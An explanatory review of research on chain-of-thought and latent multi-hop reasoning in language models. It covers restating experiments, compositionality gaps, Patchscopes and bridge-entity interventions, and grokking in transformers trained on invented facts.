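The left-hand column looks like reasoning, and every line in it is correct. But a model can read those operations off the original equation without doing any arithmetic. When it reaches the answer, it still has to work out

$$\frac{(-122-10)/(-4) - 13}{2} = 10$$

all at once. With the right-hand column, it does one small calculation at a time and can forget everything above the latest line.

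Models that restated the equation after every operation got 97.3% of the answers right. Those that only named operations got 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% for models that answered without steps. The gap hardly changed when the researchers gave the restating models about half as many examples to make up for their longer text. But accuracy fell significantly on problems that needed more than 12 operations, the most in the training data. Generalizing from short to long solutions worked much less well here than on the artificial graphs.

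Restating also made the models fragile. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as "add 5 to both sides". This does no harm if the model then subtracts 5. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced, the models that restated equations solved 190 problems, while those that never did solved 428. A mistake in one restated equation tended to carry over into the next.

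The other models were robust because their answers depended little on what they had written. Even without interference, 16.6% of their correct answers followed an incorrect derivation, and with interference the share rose as high as 35%. For the restating models it never exceeded 3%. Nadgir and colleagues recommend restating at moderate intervals as a compromise. That may be sensible if models have to handle bad input, but a model whose answers depend little on its working is a poor example of robust reasoning.

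The same pattern appeared with stories. In a simple example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, Julia moves it to a leather pouch, and the question is where Nicholas will look. The test stories had 20 such events. Models trained to restate the events and write down who believed what after each one answered correctly 86.6% of the time, with a median of 852 tokens. Models that restated the events but described only the local change got 43.8% with 648 tokens. Models that picked out only the key sentences got 69.4% with 38 tokens, so length alone did not produce the benefit.

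### Does ordinary reasoning stay local?

Larger models rarely restate a problem so neatly. To test whether they still depend on recent text, Nadgir and colleagues restricted the attention of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the prompt and a window of the most recent tokens. The window was less than a tenth as long as the average written solution. Both models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy on the school problems of GSM8K and 80% on the harder MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-14B kept 65% and Qwen3-32B about 80%.

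As a control, the smaller model attended to the prompt and the same number of earlier tokens picked at random. It kept almost none of its accuracy on the mathematics and 27% of it on the science questions, where it scored below chance. This control is somewhat weak, because randomly picked tokens don't form coherent text. The vectors in the window may also carry some information from older tokens, because the model computed them while those tokens were still in view. However, the researchers point to work by Milad Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), who also found that reasoning models keep their accuracy when they work from the prompt and recent tokens alone. On mathematics at least, most of the information a model needs for its next step seems to be in the prompt and recent tokens.

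### How a network picks up where it left off

Writing down a result helps only if the network can combine it with the right piece of the input. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how small transformers do this. They used tasks of the form

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the next input and $s_t$ is the running result. One was parity, which asks whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Here $F$ flips the result at every 1 and leaves it alone at every 0. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1, the network writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last of these is the answer.

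The previous result is already in the residual stream at the current position, because it is the token the network has just written. The next input is earlier in the prompt. An attention head in the first layer attends to the marker at the end of the input, and the network computes how many results it has written by comparing the marker's position with the current one. A head in the second layer uses this count to fetch the matching input, and the second layer's MLP then applies $F$. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, and the attention patterns in their trained networks matched it closely.

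Nothing in the attention part is specific to parity. To check this, the researchers trained a network to copy its input, then retrained only the second layer's MLP on parity, and the network reached 100% accuracy. It had kept its loop and replaced the operation inside it, which is close to what a programmer would mean by a procedure. But the network tracks its position with codes it learned for each position during training, so it has no learned code for positions that training never reached. It also had only two layers, with one attention head in each.

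### When a longer chain is worse

If every step has a small chance of going wrong, a long chain will often fail. With an error rate of 1% per step, and no way to correct mistakes, 50 steps give a wrong answer about 40% of the time. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a more general bound. Let $R_i$ be the model's expected loss at step $i$ when all earlier steps are correct. For a chain of $T$ steps with $k$ tokens in each,

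$$R_{\text{chain}} \le C\,k \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$. The model never has to see the whole task in training, or any direct answer to it. But it must be good at every step, and each state must contain what the next step needs. In their experiments too, models that wrote their steps could handle longer problems than those in training, and keeping track of the current state was crucial.

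Small losses still add up as the chain gets longer, so writing out the steps should hurt on some tasks. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found such tasks in formal logic. This was unexpected, because written steps usually help with logic. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which the large gains from written steps were mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic.

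Tong and colleagues built a dataset of over 23 million logical statements, such as "p implies p", each with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to judge the statements. Some models wrote the proof first, while others gave the verdict immediately. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

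The result depended on the shape of the task. The researchers call broad, shallow tasks boules, after the round loaf. These tasks have a great variety of statements with fairly short proofs, and writing helped on them, especially in larger models. Baguettes are tasks with little variety, and the deepest of them needs very long proofs. The direct models did better on these. The largest gap, about 50 percentage points, came from a 7-billion-parameter model on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

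The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often gave no verdict because they never stopped writing. The results therefore don't show that models reasoned better without writing proofs. The direct models may not have needed a proof either. In the narrowest task, they only had to determine whether a particular item was on a list, which attention can check in a single pass. A shortcut is also most likely to keep working on longer examples when the problems are all very similar.

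A simpler experiment pointed to another cause. A one-layer transformer learned separate chains of symbols and had to say whether one symbol led to another. Adding chains made the version that answered directly do worse but didn't affect the version that wrote out its steps first. When the chains were longer, writing out the steps worked less well than answering directly. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the research for a wider audience, explains that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer.

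Nadgir and colleagues' account would predict this kind of trouble. The transformer had to list a whole chain before giving its verdict, so its last token depended on the entire list. A running note such as "not found yet" might have helped, though Tong and colleagues did not report trying one. A trace that stopped as soon as it reached the symbol in question did worse. The logic proofs are harder to explain this way, because they restated the current position after each move and still ran on without end. Perhaps the backtracking in them caused this, since a model that returns from a dead end has to recall what it has already tried.

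These models imitated fixed proofs. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to stop in time or to choose a shorter route, so the 50-point gap may not carry over to current reasoning models.

### The charge that written reasoning is a mirage

The strongest argument against treating written reasoning as evidence of general ability came from Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string.

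The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. Then the researchers withheld one combination from training, the second operation applied twice. The models had seen that operation in both first and second place, but only 0.01% of their complete solutions were correct. They wrote the correct intermediate string and then gave the wrong answer. The researchers think the models followed the most similar procedure from training.

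Another test presented the operations in the reverse of the order the models had learned. The models gave the right answer every time, even though every derivation they wrote was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could apply them in the order it had learned and still produce the right string. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

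These experiments are a real problem for any claim that writing out steps is enough for a model to chain them. The networks had seen the individual steps before and the steps were written out, yet the networks had learned whole sequences of steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports a related failure in ordinarily pretrained models. The models were given examples of simple tasks, such as swapping two words or replacing words with their opposites, and asked to do both at once. Worked examples did not reliably help, because the models often wrote two steps but matched the intermediate one to the wrong examples.

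The results don't support the broader conclusion that written reasoning is only a mirage beyond the training distribution. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to push a network towards a general rule for combining them, and Li and Webb found that variety pushed networks from token statistics to rules. The models also picked up the new combination quickly when fine-tuning included a share of only 0.015% of unseen data, so they probably already had most of what they needed. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same puzzles. Small size therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show how these models handle kinds of problems they have practised in thousands of forms.

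Their theorem is weaker support than it looks. It bounds the error on test problems by

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the test contains only new combinations, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound exceeds $2B$, which is more than the loss can ever be. So it allows complete failure and perfect success alike.

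It makes more sense to measure the distance between steps than between whole problems. Liang and colleagues do this, and their bound adds a term for each step that differs from training. A long problem can therefore be new as a whole but still easy if its steps are familiar. Zhao and colleagues' puzzles could be hard on this measure too, because the model had to read each step from an instruction containing an unfamiliar pair of operations.

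Other results fall in between. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small transformers trained with written steps scored 92% on a sorting task outside their training distribution, against 18% for those trained without. On another task, neither kind generalised, whatever form the written steps took. The mirage argument survives as a warning that a fluent derivation can come from a recipe that fails as soon as the combination changes, and that only a test with new combinations will expose this.

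### Whether the writing does the work

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, raises a different objection. Even when written steps lead to better answers, the reasoning might take place in the activations, and the text might reflect only part of it. Wang distinguishes three explanations that most experiments don't separate. The better answers could come from the content of the text, the path of the model's internal states, or simply more computation in any form.

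This position paper relies mainly on other people's experiments. In some, a probe predicted from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct before the model had written the relevant reasoning. In others, researchers improved a model's reasoning by changing a few internal features, without asking it to write any steps. The finding that strings of dots can replace a readable chain of thought supports the explanation that the benefit comes from extra computation, but Wang argues that computation alone can't explain why particular internal states matter so much. He concludes that researchers should treat latent reasoning as the "default working hypothesis". He doesn't claim that it holds for every task, and he accepts that the text can matter more when a task forces a model to rely on it.

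Wang also sets two conditions for strong evidence that the text matters. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and equally long text without that content should not help as much. Nadgir and colleagues' experiments come close to meeting both conditions. When they replaced the current equation with one from a different problem, the restating models tended to ignore the earlier work and solve the new equation. In the story task, long narration without a record of people's beliefs did worse than a few key sentences.

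That is good evidence that those models needed the text to reach their answers, though their training had taught them to depend on it. Older experiments on ordinary models, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that answers often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed written steps. Kambhampati's laboratory got a similar result with wrong and irrelevant traces. These findings can both be true, because a model needs written reasoning mainly for questions that take more steps than its layers can perform in one pass.

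The title of Wang's paper also suggests a sharper choice between activations and written text than there is. In the equation task, the step from $2x+13=33$ to $2x=20$ happens in the activations, the only place a transformer computes anything. The written line carries the result to the next pass. A model that solves the equation this way needs both, much as a person doing long division on paper also works in their head, so it doesn't seem very useful to ask which one is the reasoning.

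For large models, the evidence can't yet separate the two as clearly. Attention reads the vectors at earlier positions, which may hold much more than the words themselves. When Qwen3 works from a short window, it may be relying on what the recent text states or on unwritten results stored in those vectors. One way to find out would be to replace the window with a plain paraphrase, recompute the vectors from that text alone, and see whether the model can still finish the problem.

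## Whether pretrained models link two facts without writing the link down

A question that requires linking two facts is about the simplest test of latent reasoning. Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, draws on the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the item that links the facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that writes "Texas" first can treat the problem as two easy questions, but a model that must answer immediately has to identify Texas, or reach Austin some other way, in a single forward pass.

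The four views lead to different predictions. If models retrieve templates, as Chollet thinks, they should do well on combinations common enough to have become patterns themselves, and badly on unusual ones. Bricken's stacked memories could retrieve Texas and use it as the query for the next lookup. Texas should then appear in the activations, and accuracy should rise gradually with the familiarity of the material. If training builds general procedures, a model that can recall both facts should be able to link them whatever the subject. If reasoning is a chain of small written steps, models should often fail when they have to answer immediately and succeed when they can write down the bridge entity first.

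Small transformers trained from scratch can acquire such a link, but that doesn't tell us whether a model picks it up from ordinary text.

### Recalling both facts and missing the answer

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both underlying questions correctly. They found that the gap did not narrow as GPT-3 models grew.

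In February 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They first checked whether the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder's name more than a description of someone else did. Then they increased that signal themselves and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder.

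In Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, the evidence was strong for the step to Stevie Wonder but only moderate for the step from him to his mother. The strength of the evidence also varied a great deal with the type of question. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second, so they seem to have improved at working out whom a question was about but not at using the result.

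### When the bridge arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the order of the layers was the reason. They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the performer is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

Their main tool was Patchscopes, a method that gets a model to describe one of its own vectors. The researchers copied the vector at "Imagine" into another prompt, where it replaced a placeholder at the end of a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). The model then continued the text. If it described John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing him. This isn't conclusive, because a model that describes the song may mention Lennon in passing.

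Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at this position in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right, mostly in the early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. Before then, information about the bridge entity has to travel from "Imagine" to the last word. They tested this partly by stopping the last word from attending to "Imagine" over several layers at a time. Combined with two other tests, this detected the transfer in at least 71% of cases in every model.

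A model that works in this order can run out of layers. If it works out "John Lennon" only after the layers that hold the fact about his wife, it can't use that fact, even though it would recall it easily if the question named Lennon. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 on average when the answer was right and at about layer 12 when it was wrong. The difference went the same way in four of the six models, though in one it was tiny. In the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so lateness can't fully explain the errors.

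The researchers then took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same word, and let the model continue from there. This let the model apply the layers in between a second time. Among questions where the model had both facts but answered wrongly, this "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the answers, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved.

These figures overstate what anyone could achieve in practice, since Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. With 32 layers there are up to

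$$\frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 496$$

such pairs. If the right answer was already a close second, one of many disturbances might have tipped the balance. Still, the result fits their account, and it suggests that many failures come from where a model holds its knowledge and not from missing knowledge.

### Shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without linking the two facts. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born, a model might output "United States" without using her birth year, either because her name often appears near that country's or because the United States is a common answer to such questions.

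Biran and colleagues had removed questions that a model still answered after they deleted part of the wording, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". But they did not check whether a question's subject and answer appear together in training text, as "Imagine" and Yoko Ono surely do. To close this gap, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (November 2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, kept only questions whose subject and answer never occur together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' real training data, most of which companies do not publish. The researchers also removed a question if either of two other models could guess the bridge entity from the name alone, as with the University of Washington and its country.

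This left 7,232 questions. For each model tested, they then excluded questions that it answered correctly even with the subject missing ("in the year the person was born..."), along with those where it wrote the bridge entity before the answer. On the remaining questions, they measured

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{number with both facts and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{number with both facts right}}.$$

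They tested 41 models. The best ones did very well with one type of bridge entity and very badly with another.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | too few to be reliable | too few to be reliable |
| City | 33 | too few to be reliable | too few to be reliable |

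A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, while a typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain person was born. Without writing out its steps, GPT-4o averaged 7.6%, but this mostly reflects the year questions, which make up 96% of the dataset. When it could write out its steps, it averaged 92.8%, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. Larger models did far better than smaller ones when they could write out their steps, but only slightly better when they couldn't.

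Without the precautions, average scores on a similar set of questions were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the celebrity questions Press's group had used, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public corpus. The compositionality gap originally measured may therefore have been too small, since shortcuts from the subject to the answer would have helped the models.

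Shortcuts could also explain the high scores for countries, because documents outside the 4.8 billion might link the subject to the answer. But when the researchers removed every question for which Google Search found such a page, the scores of the five models that still had enough questions fell by only about 3% in relative terms. OLMo 7B, a small model, allows a cleaner test because its training data are public. At some point in training, it had learned both facts for 110 questions. It also gave the right two-hop answer at some point on 13 of these, though no training sequence contained the subject and the answer together. In 12 of the 13 cases, the model learned the separate facts first and only later began to answer the combined question.

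These successes are few, but they are hard to explain unless the models link some facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do so well when the bridge entity is a country because training texts often mention facts about a country together. They also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found the bridge entity in its activations more often when that entity was a country than when it was a year. So on year questions, models often seem to fail before they reach the second fact.

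### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out shortcuts more thoroughly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, to give the models many examples of the skill. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

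Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote the link down. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

This result would be odd if the only problem were that some facts are stored in the wrong order across the layers, since facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues tried to enforce the right order in Llama 3 by training facts like "Russ is married to Hay" into the lower layers and facts like "Hay was born in Showing" into the layers above them. Accuracy stayed at chance, even when they added a training signal that pushed the model to represent Hay internally while it was reading the question. This counts against retrieving the first fact too late as a general explanation, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

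They guess that the network learns to use a bridge entity in two separate ways. Training on Russ's marriage teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, and training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input, but training doesn't require the internal form of the output to work as an input. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the network writes the word "Hay" and then reads it as an input.

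Models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The shared-document result is weak evidence of linking, because a model trained on text that mentions Russ and Showing together can learn to associate them directly.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala and its creator, Martin Odersky, in its original training, but it could not have read anything connecting Nadia with Odersky. Across 17 sets of facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first, which was well above chance. Some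 names may have helped a little, because one set gives people countries of birth and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, but a surname would not help the model identify Scala's creator.

Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, and they seem right that this model has the ability. They don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. Perhaps ordinary training data mentions Scala in so many contexts that the network learns to retrieve facts about it from an internal representation as well as from the word itself, whereas fine-tuning on a few sentences about Hay only teaches it to retrieve them from the word.

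### From Dallas to Austin

Accuracy tests show that models sometimes link facts, but not how they do it. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these favour "Austin". Another link runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

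The researchers checked the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the push towards naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened that push but hardly changed the Texas features. So the model works out the state and the kind of answer needed separately, then combines them.

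The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and even features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although some of these swaps required making the features stronger than they would normally be.

If the model had only a stored association between this question and "Austin", changing an internal representation of Texas would not produce Sacramento. The part of the network that retrieves capitals looks up the capital of whatever place is represented in the residual stream. It works much like a function with an argument, even though the network was trained only to predict text. But the model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so even in this showcase example it did not rely on two-step reasoning alone. When a question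 is familiar, a direct association and two-step reasoning can both occur in the same forward pass, and both may contribute to the answer.

### An answer that appears before the bridge

If models resolve one link after another, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four links. They found many cases where the answer became readable before the bridge entity.

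On two-link questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 5, at the subject of the question, and the answer at about layer 10, at the last word. On four-link questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4 and the first bridge entity at about layer 6. The order also varied among questions with the same number of links. Where the researchers could detect both in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37% of two-link questions, 46% of three-link questions and 70% of four-link questions.

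Liu and colleagues argue that the wording of the whole question activates several likely entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in the later layers selects the relevant one. They compare an answer activated this early to an intuition. On this account, a model does not work through the links strictly in order, and going from bridge to answer is only the most likely of several routes.

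That is plausible, and the direct link from Dallas to Austin looks like a small example of it. The evidence for the inversion is weaker. Vectors from early layers often produce noisy text in Patchscopes, and common answers, such as large countries, can appear by chance. When the researchers applied one of their filters for this noise, the average lead on four-link questions in Llama 3 shrank to less than a fifth of a layer. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came well before the answer on average, even with four links.

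To test whether a model uses the early answer, the researchers disturbed activations at different words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few words reduced that probability more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect. Llama 3 shows the clearer inversion, so its early answers may be readable without contributing much to its output. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models process links in a fixed order, with one link per group of layers, than against the idea that bridge entities help to produce answers.

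### Spiders and ants

Anthropic published the evidence on the newest models in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some other analyses on Opus 4.6. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which a small part of its activity is available to many processes at once. According to Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), this is the part that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

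The researchers developed a refinement of the logit lens, which works badly early in the stack because the network represents things differently there. Their version first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, on average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over a thousand texts and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ before the unembedding step gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary then has its own direction at each layer.

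One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts with randomly chosen replacements. The matching answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer 8, and the swap would then have changed the answer directly. To test this, they also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's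 depth, so the model was using the bridge entity before it had computed the answer.

The same swap of France for China could change the capital, the language and the continent that a model gave. Across 16 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the intervention succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. A single swap would be unlikely to change several kinds of answer if the model stored a separate pattern for each kind of question. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

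In one example, Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The values 21, 42 and 49 all began to rise in the middle layers at about the same time, but they reached the top of the list in the order of the calculation. So Liu and colleagues' view that several candidates rise together and the older view that the steps happen one after another could both be partly right.

The researchers tested only well-known facts in these experiments, and they chose prompts whose bridge entity was a single word with its own direction. A failed swap may mean that the model took a shortcut, or only that the direction matched the model's representation poorly. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on Claude because its weights are private, but the method also works on open models.

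### What holds, and for which models

Some pretrained models do link two facts without writing the link down. The best evidence comes from OLMo 7B, where the training data contained no direct connection, from Llama 3 8B, where Balesni and colleagues had invented one of the facts, and from the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Claude 4.5 models. Nobody has shown that any of these models does it reliably. Even when the model has both facts, it succeeds about 83% of the time when the link is a country and 6% when it is a year. A general procedure for linking facts should not be this uneven. The unevenness is what one would expect if Bricken is right, and the large gain from writing the bridge entity down favours the view that models reason in small written steps.

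The swap results are harder to explain if models only retrieve finished answers or whole-question templates. Once a model has a suitable representation of France or a spider, several operations can use it. The main difficulty may be getting the bridge entity into that form. In the France and China experiment, swaps worked best for countries, which the lens detected most strongly, and poorly for number words, which it detected least. Years are also numbers, so this could be the same weakness that Yang and colleagues found, or it could be a fault of the lens, which reads only single tokens.

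The age of the tested models limits what these results imply about current systems. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023. Llama 3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in 2024, and the Claude 4.5 models in autumn 2025. The only accuracy figures with strict controls for shortcuts therefore come from models that were about two years old or more by October 2026. The Claude 4.5 results show that bridge entities still causally affect answers in much stronger systems, but those tests used familiar facts and don't show whether accuracy has risen above 6% when the bridge entity is a year.

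## How training makes the linking of facts reusable, or fails to

Researchers seldom know what data a pretrained model was trained on, so experiments on such models can rarely settle why they link some facts and not others. A model that fails to link two facts may have lacked either the right examples or the right architecture. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a transformer from scratch on facts about a small invented world. They then know all the training data, and they decide which facts appear only on their own, which appear in combination, and which combinations to hold out for testing.

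Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of facts that several later studies have reused. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 random relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 facts. The entities and relations are meaningless tokens, but the task is easier to explain with names. Suppose Ada's teacher is Bo and Bo's home town is Dell. Given "Ada, teacher, home town", the network should answer "Dell" without writing "Bo" first.

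The training data contain all 40,000 facts as single statements, plus many two-hop questions with their answers. The researchers build these questions from only 95% of the facts (the combined facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appear only as single statements.

### Grokking

An eight-layer transformer trained on these data answered over 99% of the training questions correctly after about 14,000 weight updates, but its accuracy on new questions built from combined facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and its accuracy on the new questions slowly climbed to nearly 100%, which took around 50 times as long as fitting the training data. Researchers use the term grokking for generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, on small algorithmic tasks.

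To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues replaced activations inside the network at many points during training and checked the effect on its answers. Early on, the network seems to have linked each question directly to its answer, going from "Ada, teacher, home town" to "Dell" without first retrieving Bo. Later, it did two lookups in sequence. The lower layers retrieved Bo, storing the result at the word "teacher" by layer 5, and the upper layers combined that result with "home town" to retrieve Dell.

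The researchers explain the switch by how much each circuit has to store. Let $N$ be the number of combined facts and $\phi$ the ratio of two-hop training questions to combined facts. The memorising circuit stores every fact and also every answer. The generalising circuit stores each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)N, \qquad S_{\text{gen}} \le 2N.$$

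In one setting, with $N = 38{,}000$ and $\phi = 7.2$, the memorising circuit has to store 311,600 items, while the other circuit stores at most 76,000. Training also includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero and so favours the circuit that stores fewer items. The memorising circuit forms first, and the network then gradually shifts to the other. Stronger weight decay sped up the shift, as this explanation predicts.

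The ratio $\phi$ mattered much more than the amount of data. Adding entities while keeping $\phi$ the same did not meaningfully change how late generalisation came. With $\phi$ at 18, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so a long delay is not inevitable. Every two-hop question has exactly one second fact, so $\phi$ is the average number of training questions in which a combined fact comes second.

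### Coming second

The same network scored zero on questions made from two isolated facts, even after 2 million updates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the second lookup happening in the upper layers, because training did not push those layers to store a fact that had never come second in a question.

A network can still use isolated facts in some tasks. In another experiment, the network learned people's attributes, such as age, and had to identify the older of two people. After grokking, it could do this for people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers retrieve both ages at once and the upper layers then compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact.

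In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two positions separately in the same world, using four kinds of new question. The last column of the table is for a modified network, described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network that repeats its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| combined | combined | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | combined | over 80% | 97% |
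| combined | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

The standard network had learned each fact involved. Even after 3.5 million training updates, it succeeded only when the second fact came from the pool used in training questions.

An earlier experiment shows that even being in that pool is not enough. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, removed the training questions in which certain facts came second but kept those in which the same facts came first. The network then failed on new questions in which those facts came second, while its other answers were unaffected. So a network could have learned that Bo's home town is Dell, and use this fact to name the mayor of Bo's home town, but still fail to name the home town of Ada's teacher, Bo. Facts that came second more often in training also became usable in that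 position sooner, which fits the importance of $\phi$.

Ye and colleagues describe three stages in training a network on two-hop questions, which require linking two facts. The network first memorises its training data, then answers new questions built from facts it has already seen combined with others. Much later, it answers questions whose first fact it has seen only on its own. It reached this last stage when 80% of the facts were combined with others in training, but not when 50% or 30% were. When the researchers trained the network on two-hop questions alone, without separate statements of each fact, it still generalised to new combinations, but later in training.

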